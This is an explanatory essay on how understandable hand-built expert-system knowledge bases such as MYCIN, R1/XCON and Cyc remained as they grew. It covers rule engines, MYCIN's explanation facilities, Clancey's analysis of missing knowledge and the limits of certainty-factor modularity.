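# How Understandable Large Hand-Built Knowledge Bases Remained as They Grew: MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

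## What is a hand-built knowledge base, and in what ways can one be understandable?

A knowledge base is a collection of facts and rules about a subject, such as infectious disease or computer parts. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to a case to produce a diagnosis, a plan or an answer. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built many knowledge bases by hand. They interviewed specialists, rewrote their answers as short statements in a fixed format, ran the program on test cases, and went back to the specialists when the output was wrong. People who did this work were called knowledge engineers. The finished programs were usually called expert systems, which Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982), in *The Organization of Expert Systems*, defined as programs that solve substantial problems generally thought to be difficult and to require expertise.

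A person wrote every item in a hand-built knowledge base, and another person can in principle look it up, dispute it and correct it. Neural networks have nothing comparable. Some researchers now expect neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs, to be easier to understand than neural networks alone. Hand-built knowledge bases can help test that expectation because they include the largest symbolic systems that people ever tried to keep understandable by hand.

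### How a rule system works

Most of the early expert systems held their knowledge as production rules, which are IF-THEN statements that draw a conclusion or take an action when their conditions hold. The form is very old. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the rule-based system MYCIN, mentions a collection of 20,000 to 30,000 Babylonian tablets. About a fifth of them contain if-then omens, including medical omens that give a prognosis for a symptom.

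An invented system for ailing houseplants will show the machinery. It has three rules:

- Waterlogging rule: IF the leaves are yellow AND the soil is wet, THEN the roots are waterlogged.
- Repotting rule: IF the roots are waterlogged, THEN the advice is to repot the plant.
- Feeding rule: IF the leaves are yellow, THEN the advice is to feed the plant.

These rules are the knowledge base, and they stay the same from one plant to the next. Facts about the current plant go into a separate store, the working memory, which the rules read and change.

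The engine repeats three steps. First, it finds every rule whose conditions are met by the facts in working memory, which is called matching. Next, it chooses one of those rules, which is called conflict resolution. Then it applies the chosen rule, which changes working memory, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose a gardener types in that the leaves are yellow, and then that the soil is wet. The waterlogging rule and the feeding rule both match, so the engine has to choose between them. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes one way to do this in the rule language OPS4, which is to choose a rule that uses all of its rival's facts and at least one more, on the assumption that it fits the situation more closely. The waterlogging rule uses both facts, while the feeding rule uses only the yellow leaves, so the engine applies the waterlogging rule and adds "the roots are waterlogged" to working memory.

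On the next cycle, the repotting rule and the feeding rule match. The waterlogging rule still fits, but this engine never applies a rule twice to the same facts. Neither of the two matching rules uses the other's facts, so the engine falls back on recency, a tie-breaker that Davis and King mention in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*. It chooses the rule that uses the newest fact, which is the repotting rule. The engine prints the advice to repot the plant, then stops because it has found some advice to give.

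Working this way, from the available facts to the rules they satisfy, is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a question. Asked for advice, a backward-chaining engine finds the rules that end in advice and tries, say, the repotting rule. That rule depends on whether the roots are waterlogged. The waterlogging rule can determine this from the colour of the leaves and the state of the soil, but no rule supplies those facts, so the engine prompts the gardener for both. Backward chaining suits a consultation because the user has to supply only facts that bear on the goal. Forward chaining works well when all the data arrive together, as in a customer's order.

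Real engines add refinements. Most medical rules provide evidence, not proof, and an engine that stopped at the first conclusion would miss the evidence for competing conclusions. MYCIN, the medical system described below, tried all the rules that bore on a question and gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that expressed how strongly the evidence counted for or against it.

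### MYCIN, R1 and Cyc

MYCIN advised doctors on the choice of antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before the laboratory had finished identifying the organism. The project began at Stanford University in the spring of 1972, according to the *Preface* to the 1984 book. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, built the program with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The original version had about 200 rules and a later one about 450, Shortliffe reports in *Details of the Consultation System*. The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's last chapter, reports that they retired the knowledge base in 1978 because they had learned how difficult it was to put such a program into clinical use, even though studies had found MYCIN's decisions excellent.

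R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation called XCON, was a program that configured computers. Digital let customers choose their own mix of parts for its VAX machines, so most orders were one of a kind, and someone had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything should go. Digital had tried to automate the job with ordinary software and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978. He writes in *The Formative Years* that a prototype of about 250 rules was ready by the following April, that the program had about 750 by September, and that Digital's factories used it regularly from January 1980. Over the next decade it grew to many thousands of rules, and the staff who maintained it found it harder and harder to change.

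Cyc covers a far wider subject, the common sense that people seldom write down, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once or that a glass of water held upside down will spill. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and a company, Cycorp, took it over in the mid-1990s. Its builders wrote their statements in a formal logical language, and the knowledge base came to hold millions of them. Unlike MYCIN, Cyc lasted more than a decade, as both a research project and a commercial product, and Lenat led the work until his death in 2023.

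### What the builders hoped for

Researchers first kept knowledge apart from the program for a practical reason. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford system that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, had facts about chemistry written into its program code. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, gives the example of carbon's atomic weight, which was written inside a function that a programmer had to edit whenever a new element or isotope came up. Once the team moved such facts into plain lists of data, adding one became trivial.

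In a 1958 paper, John McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve by telling it new facts, without reprogramming it. MYCIN's designers extended this idea from simple facts to judgement. The opening chapter of their book lists three aims: expert-level solutions, a program that people could understand, and enough flexibility to take in new knowledge easily. They first considered a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, but chose rules partly because the physicians Cohen and Axline found them easier to follow. Cohen and Axline could read a chain of rules as a line of reasoning and criticise it. Each rule was meant to be a piece of knowledge that a person could use, understand or modify without regard to the rest.

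There was a technical argument for this hope. In a conventional program, a new procedure has no effect until a programmer also writes an instruction elsewhere that calls it. A rule needs no such call, because its own conditions determine when it applies. Davis and King pointed out that many rule-based systems would therefore still behave more or less sensibly as rules were removed one after another, whereas losing a procedure generally cripples a conventional program. McDermott drew the same lesson from R1 in 1980 and called refining and extending such a system's knowledge "quite easy". He had good grounds at the time, because six experts had checked R1's work on 50 orders in Digital's formal trial and found 12 mistakes, all of which he could fix easily. But at the time of the trial, the program was less than a year old and McDermott still made the changes himself.

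The system also could not have been built without inspection. *Knowledge Engineering* gives three reasons. Builders improve an expert system in small steps, and they can't take the next one without knowing why the last version did well or badly. Much of the criticism has to come from specialists who know nothing about the code. The methods are also rules of thumb, used for problems that have no practical mathematical procedure.

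### Five senses of "understandable"

The word "understandable" covered several different abilities in these plans, and the houseplant system shows how they come apart.

The most modest of them is readability, which means that a person can read a single rule or fact and say what it states. All three plant rules are readable in this sense. The MYCIN rule that Stefik and colleagues reproduce is too, for a reader with some medical vocabulary. It states roughly that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is bacteroides. R1's rules were harder to read. *R1*, the conference version of McDermott's report (McDermott, 1980), prints an English translation of one with eight conditions, about placing a single type of circuit module. The working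 version was in OPS4, where each condition was a list of constants and variables. McDermott had also sorted the rules by subtask so that each could assume certain things about the state of the job. That kept the rules short, but a reader had to know the subtask to know what a rule assumed.

A knowledge base is traceable if a person can see which rules and facts produced a particular answer. For the yellow plant in wet soil, the record lists the waterlogging rule and then the repotting rule, and a gardener can check both in a few seconds. The engine can keep such a record however large the knowledge base becomes, so the answers remain traceable, but the record may become less useful as it gets longer. McDermott reports that R1 applied an average of 1,056 rules per order on the 50 trial orders, and a complete list of that many steps is harder to study than a list of two.

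Even with a complete trace, a person may be unable to say why a rule is believed to be true, which is what justification requires. Yellow leaves and wet soil point to waterlogged roots because water fills the air spaces in the soil, the roots run short of oxygen and take up fewer nutrients, and the leaves lose their green. None of this explanation is in the knowledge base. Its absence matters most in cases where the rule may not hold. A bog plant lives in wet soil and may have yellow leaves for another reason, so someone who knows the mechanism will hesitate to apply the rule, while someone who has only the rule will repot the plant. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that a MYCIN user would sometimes like a rule's justification in terms of the underlying theory and could not get it.

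Predictability is the ability to tell in advance what the whole system will do with a new case, which takes more than knowing all the rules. Under the three plant rules, a yellow plant in wet soil could get either a new pot or a dose of plant food, and the tie-breakers determine which. The simplest kind of engine has no special tie-breakers and applies the first rule on the list that fits, so it would recommend plant food if the feeding rule came first. Davis and King cite a family of psychological simulations by Allen Newell in which some programs differed only in the order of two rules but behaved very differently. They concluded that reading a set of rules tends to show what a system may know but not how it works. They thought conventional programs had the opposite fault, with the order of events fairly plain to a reader but the knowledge buried in the code. In R1, an average of about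 three different rules could follow any given rule, so predicting a whole configuration meant working through about a thousand such branchings. Predictability does not depend on readability either, since a gardener who has used the plant program for years may guess its advice nearly every time without ever having seen a rule.

The last sense, maintainability, means that a person can change one part and know what else will change. It is close to what Davis and King call modularity, the degree to which someone can add, delete or replace one unit of a program without unanticipated changes to the others. Suppose a second gardener adds a rule to the plant system: IF the leaves are yellow AND the plant stands in shade, THEN the advice is to move it into the light. The new rule is short, clear and sensible, and the other three rules are unchanged. An owner then enters that a plant has yellow leaves,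 has wet soil and stands in shade, in that order. The waterlogging rule and the shade rule both match. Each uses two facts, and neither includes all the facts of the other, so recency decides between them. The shade is the newest fact, so the engine advises more light and stops without telling the owner about the roots. If the owner had entered the shade before the soil, the advice would have been to repot. Anyone can read each of the four rules, and the trace for either answer is complete and correct. But to foresee the fault, the second gardener would have had to compare the new rule with the old ones, know both tie-breakers, and think of a plant that was both in shade and overwatered.

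## How did MYCIN explain its conclusions, and what did the explanations leave out?

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, which displayed the rule behind the question the program had just put to the user. The rule appeared in LISP, MYCIN's programming language, so the display helped only programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the 1984 MYCIN book, recounts how the project's members came to believe, over their weekly meetings, that an English version would help physicians too, because it would partly justify the question. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the only explanation the program could offer was still a single translated rule.

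In the same year Gorry, an MIT researcher who had worked on a program for diagnosing kidney failure, argued that physicians would need much more. They would have to see the steps of a deduction and the facts behind it so that they could correct them. The Stanford group agreed, and explanation became a main focus of its research for the next two years. Randall Davis, a doctoral student, developed the RULE command into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Carlisle Scott, a master's student, extended one of Shortliffe's programs, which answered typed questions after a consultation.

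### Translating rules and recording their use

MYCIN could translate its rules into English automatically because the team built every rule from a library of about 60 basic parts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows one rule in both LISP and English. Its first condition in LISP is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME tested whether a property of an object had a certain value. Here the object is the organism under discussion (CNTXT), the property is its Gram stain (GRAM), a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two groups, and the value is negative (GRAMNEG). SAME also had an English pattern with blanks for the object, property and value, so MYCIN could print that the Gram stain of the organism is "gramneg". Under the full rule, a Gram-negative, spherical organism is probably Neisseria, with a certainty factor of 0.8.

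When a builder made a new rule from the standard parts, MYCIN could translate it into English automatically, so nobody had to write a separate description that might later no longer match the rule. The fixed format also let other routines search the rules by content. To find every rule that could identify Neisseria, a routine went through the rules about an organism's identity and looked for that name in one specific blank.

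Translation made single rules readable, but tracing a conclusion also required a record of the consultation, which the team called the history tree. Each point in the tree was a goal, such as identifying an organism. For each goal, MYCIN stored any question it had asked the user, the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule's condition raised a new goal, that goal became a branch below the rule.

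### One exchange

In an example of WHY and HOW from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY instead of answering. MYCIN first printed its interpretation of WHY, in case the user had meant something else. It then gave the purpose of the question, which was to determine the organism's category, and displayed Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions were that the organism was Gram-negative, was rod-shaped, and could grow with or without oxygen. The open condition was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that also held, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

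Each WHY moved up one level of the history tree. When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN replied that the category was needed to determine the organism's identity, and displayed Rule 003, which links the two. HOW moved down the tree. Every line of the display had a number, so the user could type HOW 1.3 to find out how MYCIN had established the organism's use of oxygen. The reply cited Rule 027, which had given a certainty factor of 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that can't tolerate it. When the user typed HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

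The user had gone from a puzzling question up to the diagnosis it served, and back down to one of the user's own answers, with four short commands. The displays showed the actual rules the engine was using, but only one at a time. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, point out that anyone who wanted the overall line of reasoning had to call up all the rules and put them together. MYCIN could combine several rules into one summary if the user typed a number after WHY, but the two researchers found that users seldom did this.

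### Questions after the consultation

Once MYCIN had given its advice, a user could type questions in ordinary English. The program replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question, and passed it to a routine written for that type. It did not analyse grammar, but this crude method worked tolerably well because the vocabulary of infectious disease is narrow.

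The most interesting questions were about things MYCIN had not done. In one example, a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. The routine found the only rule that could have identified streptococcus, Rule 033, and offered to explain why the rule had failed. The rule required a spherical organism, and MYCIN already had information that this one was not spherical. In response to a further question, the routine reported that the organism was definitely rod-shaped, which excluded every other shape. A printed list of the rules MYCIN had used would not have included this explanation.

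These routines could do little reasoning. A user who wanted to know whether two organisms were the same had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers. The routines also could not read the inference engine's code. Instead, a programmer had built into each routine an account of how the relevant part of the engine behaved, so answers about the engine were only as accurate as that account. Around 1980 the Stanford group collected examples of poor answers and found further causes. The program did not keep track of the conversation, and some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had been said earlier.

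### Correcting a rule with TEIRESIAS

Davis wrote TEIRESIAS so that a medical expert who knew nothing about programming could find and fix a fault in MYCIN. Davis (1979) works through a complete session in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*. MYCIN has concluded that a patient's infection is due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and names two other organisms that MYCIN should have found.

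TEIRESIAS starts from the wrong answer and works back through the record. It displays Rule 184, which had concluded *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert says the rule is correct but should have failed here, because MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the condition that stopped each one. The expert finds both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing. The program can now ask the expert for one rule that has a known conclusion and applies to this patient, rather than for general knowledge about blood infections. Davis thought this focus was valuable because experts may never have put such a rule into words.

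The expert types the new rule in English. TEIRESIAS misreads it, turning two conditions into four, and the expert corrects the translation with a simple editor. TEIRESIAS then checks the rule against what Davis called rule models, statistical summaries of the existing rules on a topic. Most rules about category that include conditions on the infection and the site of the culture also include one on where the organism entered the body. The new rule does not, so TEIRESIAS suggests adding the condition that the organism entered through the gut, as it had in this patient, and the expert accepts. TEIRESIAS stores the rule with its author, its date, the case that prompted it and a short reason for adding it, then runs the consultation again, this time without the three errors. MYCIN can now work out the category, so Rule 184 fails, and another rule that depends on the category supplies the two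 missing organisms.

Davis arranged the session as a demonstration. He created the fault by deleting a working rule, chosen because its absence would show off many of TEIRESIAS's features, and the name stored with the replacement is "Dr. Davis". The session therefore shows that the method could work, but not how often a practising physician would complete it. The final check covered only the patient whose case had exposed the fault.

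Davis asked for a written reason because the project's experts had sometimes been astonished to find that anyone had added an old rule. In the example, the stored reason is that MYCIN had failed to determine the category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong conclusion. A later reader can learn from this what was wrong with the program when someone added the new rule, but not any medical grounds for believing it.

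### What the evaluations measured

The best-known test of MYCIN assessed its advice (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

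Eight outside authorities on meningitis then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
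|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior specialist | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, and the best of the faculty specialists reached 62.5%. The physicians who had treated the patients did as well as MYCIN on the last two measures, but they tended to prescribe several broad-acting drugs where one or none would have done. With only ten cases, the ranking near the top is uncertain. Yu and colleagues found a significant difference among all ten prescribers, including the student, so their test doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The results are strong evidence that MYCIN prescribed at about their level.

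The evaluators saw only case summaries and prescriptions, not MYCIN's rules or explanations, so their high marks for its advice don't apply to its explanations. Yu and colleagues mention that MYCIN's ability to justify a recommendation might help practising physicians, but they left its acceptability to physicians for later work. If anything, the evaluation shows that a program can prescribe well whether or not it can explain why its rules are true.

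Physicians said they wanted explanations. In Teach and Shortliffe (1981), *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from -2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked highest, with an average of 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. The requirement that the program never make a wrong diagnosis scored -0.45, so these physicians were more willing to accept errors than unexplained advice.

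The sample was probably well disposed towards medical computing. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on the subject. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians, a group in which 41% returned the form. Teach and Shortliffe accept that they can't generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, although they saw no reason to expect a very different result. More importantly, the questionnaire recorded what physicians said they wanted. It did not establish what kind of explanation would satisfy them, or whether an explanation would help them catch a mistake. Later experiments took up that question.

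### The reasons missing from the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, discovered their limits through his program GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules and cases to tutor medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) writes that he was surprised by how little the explanation facility could do for a student, because reusing material that experts had already approved had seemed simple.

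One MYCIN rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. Anyone can read the rule, and a trace shows when MYCIN has used it, but a student cannot learn from either why age matters, because the reason is not in the knowledge base. Tetracycline is deposited in growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, and physicians ordinarily consider this harm too great to justify using the drug. A physician who knows this can break the rule when the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would cure it.

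Clancey doubted that the experts had supplied reasons for the rules and the knowledge engineers had thrown them away. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they followed every day, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experts don't need to go through the intermediate steps, which are the same from one patient to the next, but students do, if only as an aid to memory.

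Even an explanation that satisfies students can be false. Medical students learned that a low level of glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists later discredited this account, but it still helps students remember the sign. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. The tetracycline explanation can continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and how much detail is enough depends on what the student already knows.

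### Strategy hidden in the order of conditions

Clancey found a different gap in a rule about alcoholism. The rule checks, in order, whether the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for either of two bacteria. The order makes no logical difference, because the rule requires all five.

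The order of the conditions matters a great deal because MYCIN's backward-chaining engine takes them one at a time. MYCIN tries all its rules about types of infection to settle whether the infection is meningitis, then moves on to whether the meningitis is bacterial, and then to particular bacteria. The rule's author has in effect written a diagnostic plan that runs from the general to the specific, but the plan is recorded only in the sequence of the conditions. The condition on age saves the user from a silly question, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Only the final condition is the evidence that the rule is about. The English translation does not show these differences among the five conditions.

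A user could type WHY until MYCIN had displayed every rule on the path and still not learn why it considered meningitis before bacterial meningitis. That order reflected a medical plan that the explanations did not show. Other sequences had no medical reason for a student to find. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

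Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategic knowledge is a plan for choosing what to consider next. Structural knowledge is the classification that lets someone state such a plan in general terms, for example by dividing the causes of a disease into common and unusual ones. Support knowledge is whatever justifies a rule, such as a causal process or a social fact.

A full explanation of MYCIN's steroid rule would include its support, structure and strategy. Under the rule, when the evidence in a case of bacterial meningitis is only circumstantial, steroid treatment points to *E. coli* and two similar organisms. The support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. The structure classes steroid treatment as a condition that weakens a patient's defences, and the organisms as unusual causes of meningitis.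 The strategy is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes. MYCIN could print the rule, but it held none of this background in a form it could display. Clancey noted that its knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

### Writing the missing knowledge down

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which represented strategy and structure separately. Its diagnostic plan consisted of general rules that mentioned no disease, such as a rule to pursue any unusual causes of the condition under consideration. When the condition was bacterial meningitis, the system looked up "unusual causes" in its classification and found the relevant groups of bacteria. The same rule would work for another disease with a different list of causes. Students could now learn the plan directly instead of having to guess it from a series of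 examples, as they had with MYCIN.

Clancey needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to learn what they had meant, and he had to draw diagrams of the rule base to work out its overall design. He acknowledged that future experts would have the extra burden of classifying their knowledge as well as stating it. Explanation also became harder in one respect, because NEOMYCIN's behaviour now depended on general rules about strategy, and its builders could no longer produce a useful explanation just by translating rules into English.

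MYCIN itself contained little of the support knowledge for its rules. Clancey describes a separate demonstration program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For alcoholism, the program printed that organisms from the throat and mouth can reach the lungs and that the patient is more open to infection. The reader had to supply the rest of the story, including how the organism gets from the lungs to the brain.

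William Swartout, at MIT, set out to record the reasons behind a program's advice while the program was being built. He studied an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and more senior trainees use the program and ask him any questions they had. Some wanted to know how it calculated a figure, and some did not understand its questions. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and the reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares the usual expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The recipe still works, and an expert system can likewise work without its builder including the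 reasons for what it does.

In XPLAIN, an automatic programmer wrote the advice program from two separate bodies of knowledge that Swartout supplied. The domain model held textbook facts, such as that low potassium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can also cause. The domain principles held methods, such as how to allow for a factor that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug. The automatic programmer started from an abstract goal and combined principles with facts, step by step, to produce code that checks the patient's potassium and adjusts the dose. It recorded every step, so when a user wanted to know why the program checked potassium, XPLAIN could trace that code back to the fact and the principle behind it.

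XPLAIN's approach also made maintenance easier, since most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would apply to any drug. But the builder had to state the facts and methods precisely enough for a program to write another program from them, which is much harder than listing rules that work. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way, but not all of it, and XPLAIN did not deal with users who misunderstood its questions.

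Wallis and Shortliffe built a more modest prototype that linked causes to effects in small steps and gave every concept a complexity rating. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the prototype gave a two-step explanation that went through high calcium in the blood. If the user asked for more detail, it gave four steps. Here too, a person had to enter every link and rating by hand. Where the builder had chosen not to break a step down further, the prototype showed a short passage of stored text instead.

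### The case for the trace

Clancey judged MYCIN's trace by a purpose it did not originally have. RULE was meant to help a programmer find out what the program was doing, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that both experts and knowledge engineers continued to find the explanations valuable for debugging. These people can usually supply the medical reason themselves, but they need help to see which of several hundred rules produced a strange conclusion, or which condition stopped the right rule from applying. The history tree showed them this. According to the same chapter, a student is in a different position, because a teacher can't assume that the student already knows most of the rules and needs only a reminder.

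There were also reasons to leave the causes out. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that MYCIN would reason through the stages of an infection, but concluded that this would often be the wrong way to diagnose. Many of the stages can't be observed directly. Physicians more often infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis than the reverse, and they use the causal story afterwards to check that everything fits. A system may therefore need two partly overlapping bodies of knowledge, one for reaching answers and one for defending them. Clancey also credited the plain rule format for MYCIN's success, since it let the team build and test quickly when little was known about such systems. Because the rules could be inspected, he was able to study them closely enough to discover what was missing.

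The defence is weaker once the original builders have gone. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier report of the same analysis, states that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. The trace could lead them to the right rule, but it did not show which of the rule's conditions were medical evidence and which controlled the order of the program's work. Someone who mistook one for the other might change far more than that rule.

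## Can a rule be added or changed without regard to the others?

Many builders of expert systems thought a rule could be added or changed without regard to the others. Van Melle, who turned MYCIN's inference engine into a general-purpose tool called EMYCIN, wrote that people could add, delete or modify single rules without drastically affecting a system's performance. The builders of PUFF, an EMYCIN system that interpreted tests of lung function, reported that working in single rules had let them develop it faster than any system they had known. *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Bottaci, 1985) collects these claims and some contrary ones. Jan Aikins, who rebuilt PUFF in a different form, found that a new or altered rule could affect other rules in ways that were hard to predict.

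Both accounts of PUFF can be true, because "modular" had two meanings. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz 2013, written in the 1980s) separates them. A knowledge base has syntactic modularity if a person can insert or delete a rule without editing any other rule, and the engine still runs. Rule systems have this by design, since no rule calls another by name. Maintainability depends on semantic modularity, which a knowledge base has if inserting or deleting a rule leaves the truth and strength of the other rules unchanged.

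Some rules have both properties. If two lines are parallel, then they do not intersect, and no later addition to the knowledge base can make that less true. Heckerman and Horvitz suspect that the rule format owed its reputation to cases like this one. Rules of thumb are different, because the weight of a clue depends on what else is known. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow the example of a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Driving home, he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The alarm is now much weaker evidence of a burglary. If a rule links the alarm to a burglary with a fixed strength, that strength will be wrong either with the radio report or without it.

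### The arithmetic of certainty factors

MYCIN's certainty factors were fixed strengths of exactly this kind. If a rule's conditions were themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. When two rules with strengths x and y both supported a conclusion, the combined certainty was

x + y − xy.

Each rule in effect removes a share of the remaining doubt. A rule of strength 0.6 reduces the doubt from 1 to 0.4, and a second rule of the same strength reduces it to 0.16, so the combined certainty is 0.84. A third would raise the certainty to 0.936.

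Suppose the houseplant system has one rule that drooping leaves suggest waterlogged roots (0.6) and another that limp stems do (0.6). Both signs come from a loss of water pressure in the plant, and a plant with one nearly always has the other. A gardener who has noticed the leaves learns almost nothing more from the stems, so the certainty should stay near 0.6. The formula gives 0.84 because it counts one piece of evidence twice.

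To find out when the formula is right, Heckerman and Horvitz relate certainty factors to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a sign is when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Under a conversion that fits MYCIN's formula, a strength of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. Two independent signs of that strength have a joint ratio of 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25, which converts back to 0.84. If the signs always occur together, the pair is no stronger evidence than either sign alone, and the ratio stays at 2.5.

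"Independent" here means that the proportion of plants with both signs must equal the proportion with drooping leaves times the proportion with limp stems, both among waterlogged plants and among plants that are not waterlogged. The two plant rules fall far short of this requirement in the second group, because plants in very dry soil also droop and go limp.

An earlier analysis by Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, started from the MYCIN designers' definition and reached an even more awkward condition. For supporting evidence, the signs had to be independent both among patients without the disease and in the whole population. Two good signs of one disease are rarely independent in the whole population, because patients who have the disease tend to show both. Adams also considered signs that are independent in the whole population and among patients with the disease.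 If one patient in eleven has the disease and the first sign has a strength of 0.7, the second can have a strength of at most about 0.04.

An author can't check any of this by looking at the rule alone. The drooping-leaves rule contains only a sign, a conclusion and a number. Whether 0.6 is the right number depends on which other rules support the same conclusion and on how often their conditions occur together, both in waterlogged plants and in other plants. The right number can therefore change when somebody else adds a rule.

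The trouble gets worse when there are more than two possible answers, and MYCIN's list of possible organisms had 120 names. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine three urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls, one with only white balls and one with only black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. If the first ball is black, the mixed urn is no more likely than before. If a white ball has already come out, a black one proves that the urn is the mixed one. The same observation therefore has a strength of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. They cite a proof that the independence assumptions fail in this way whenever several pieces of evidence bear on more than two mutually exclusive possibilities.

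Other systems had the same weakness. A companion paper, *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), points out that INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, made the same assumption when it added up scores for each disease.

### The builders' own doubts

The book chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints electronic messages from February and March 1976 in which members of the MYCIN project argued about whether a rule could be added without regard to the others. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules and gave many of them very small strengths, such as 0.05 or 0.1, so that several weak signs could add up to more than 0.2, the level below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging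 the system. Yu replied that his guidelines would make this easier than it was with the older rules on blood infections, where an outsider's rule could well cause a malfunction. He wrote that adding a rule was easy but justifying it was hard, and that matters became difficult once the system began to recommend the wrong treatment.

Clancey tried to settle the argument in a memo with an invented system that advises whether to carry an umbrella. Its three rules give rain a score of 0.1 for a forecast of a 20% chance of rain, −0.9 for summer, and 0.1 for a sky full of clouds. He thought each number was right by itself. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, MYCIN's method combined them into −0.71, which makes rain very unlikely. Clancey would have said 0.5, because he gave clouds and a forecast of rain far more weight in summer, when he expected neither. He admitted that he had assumed for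 too long that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular".

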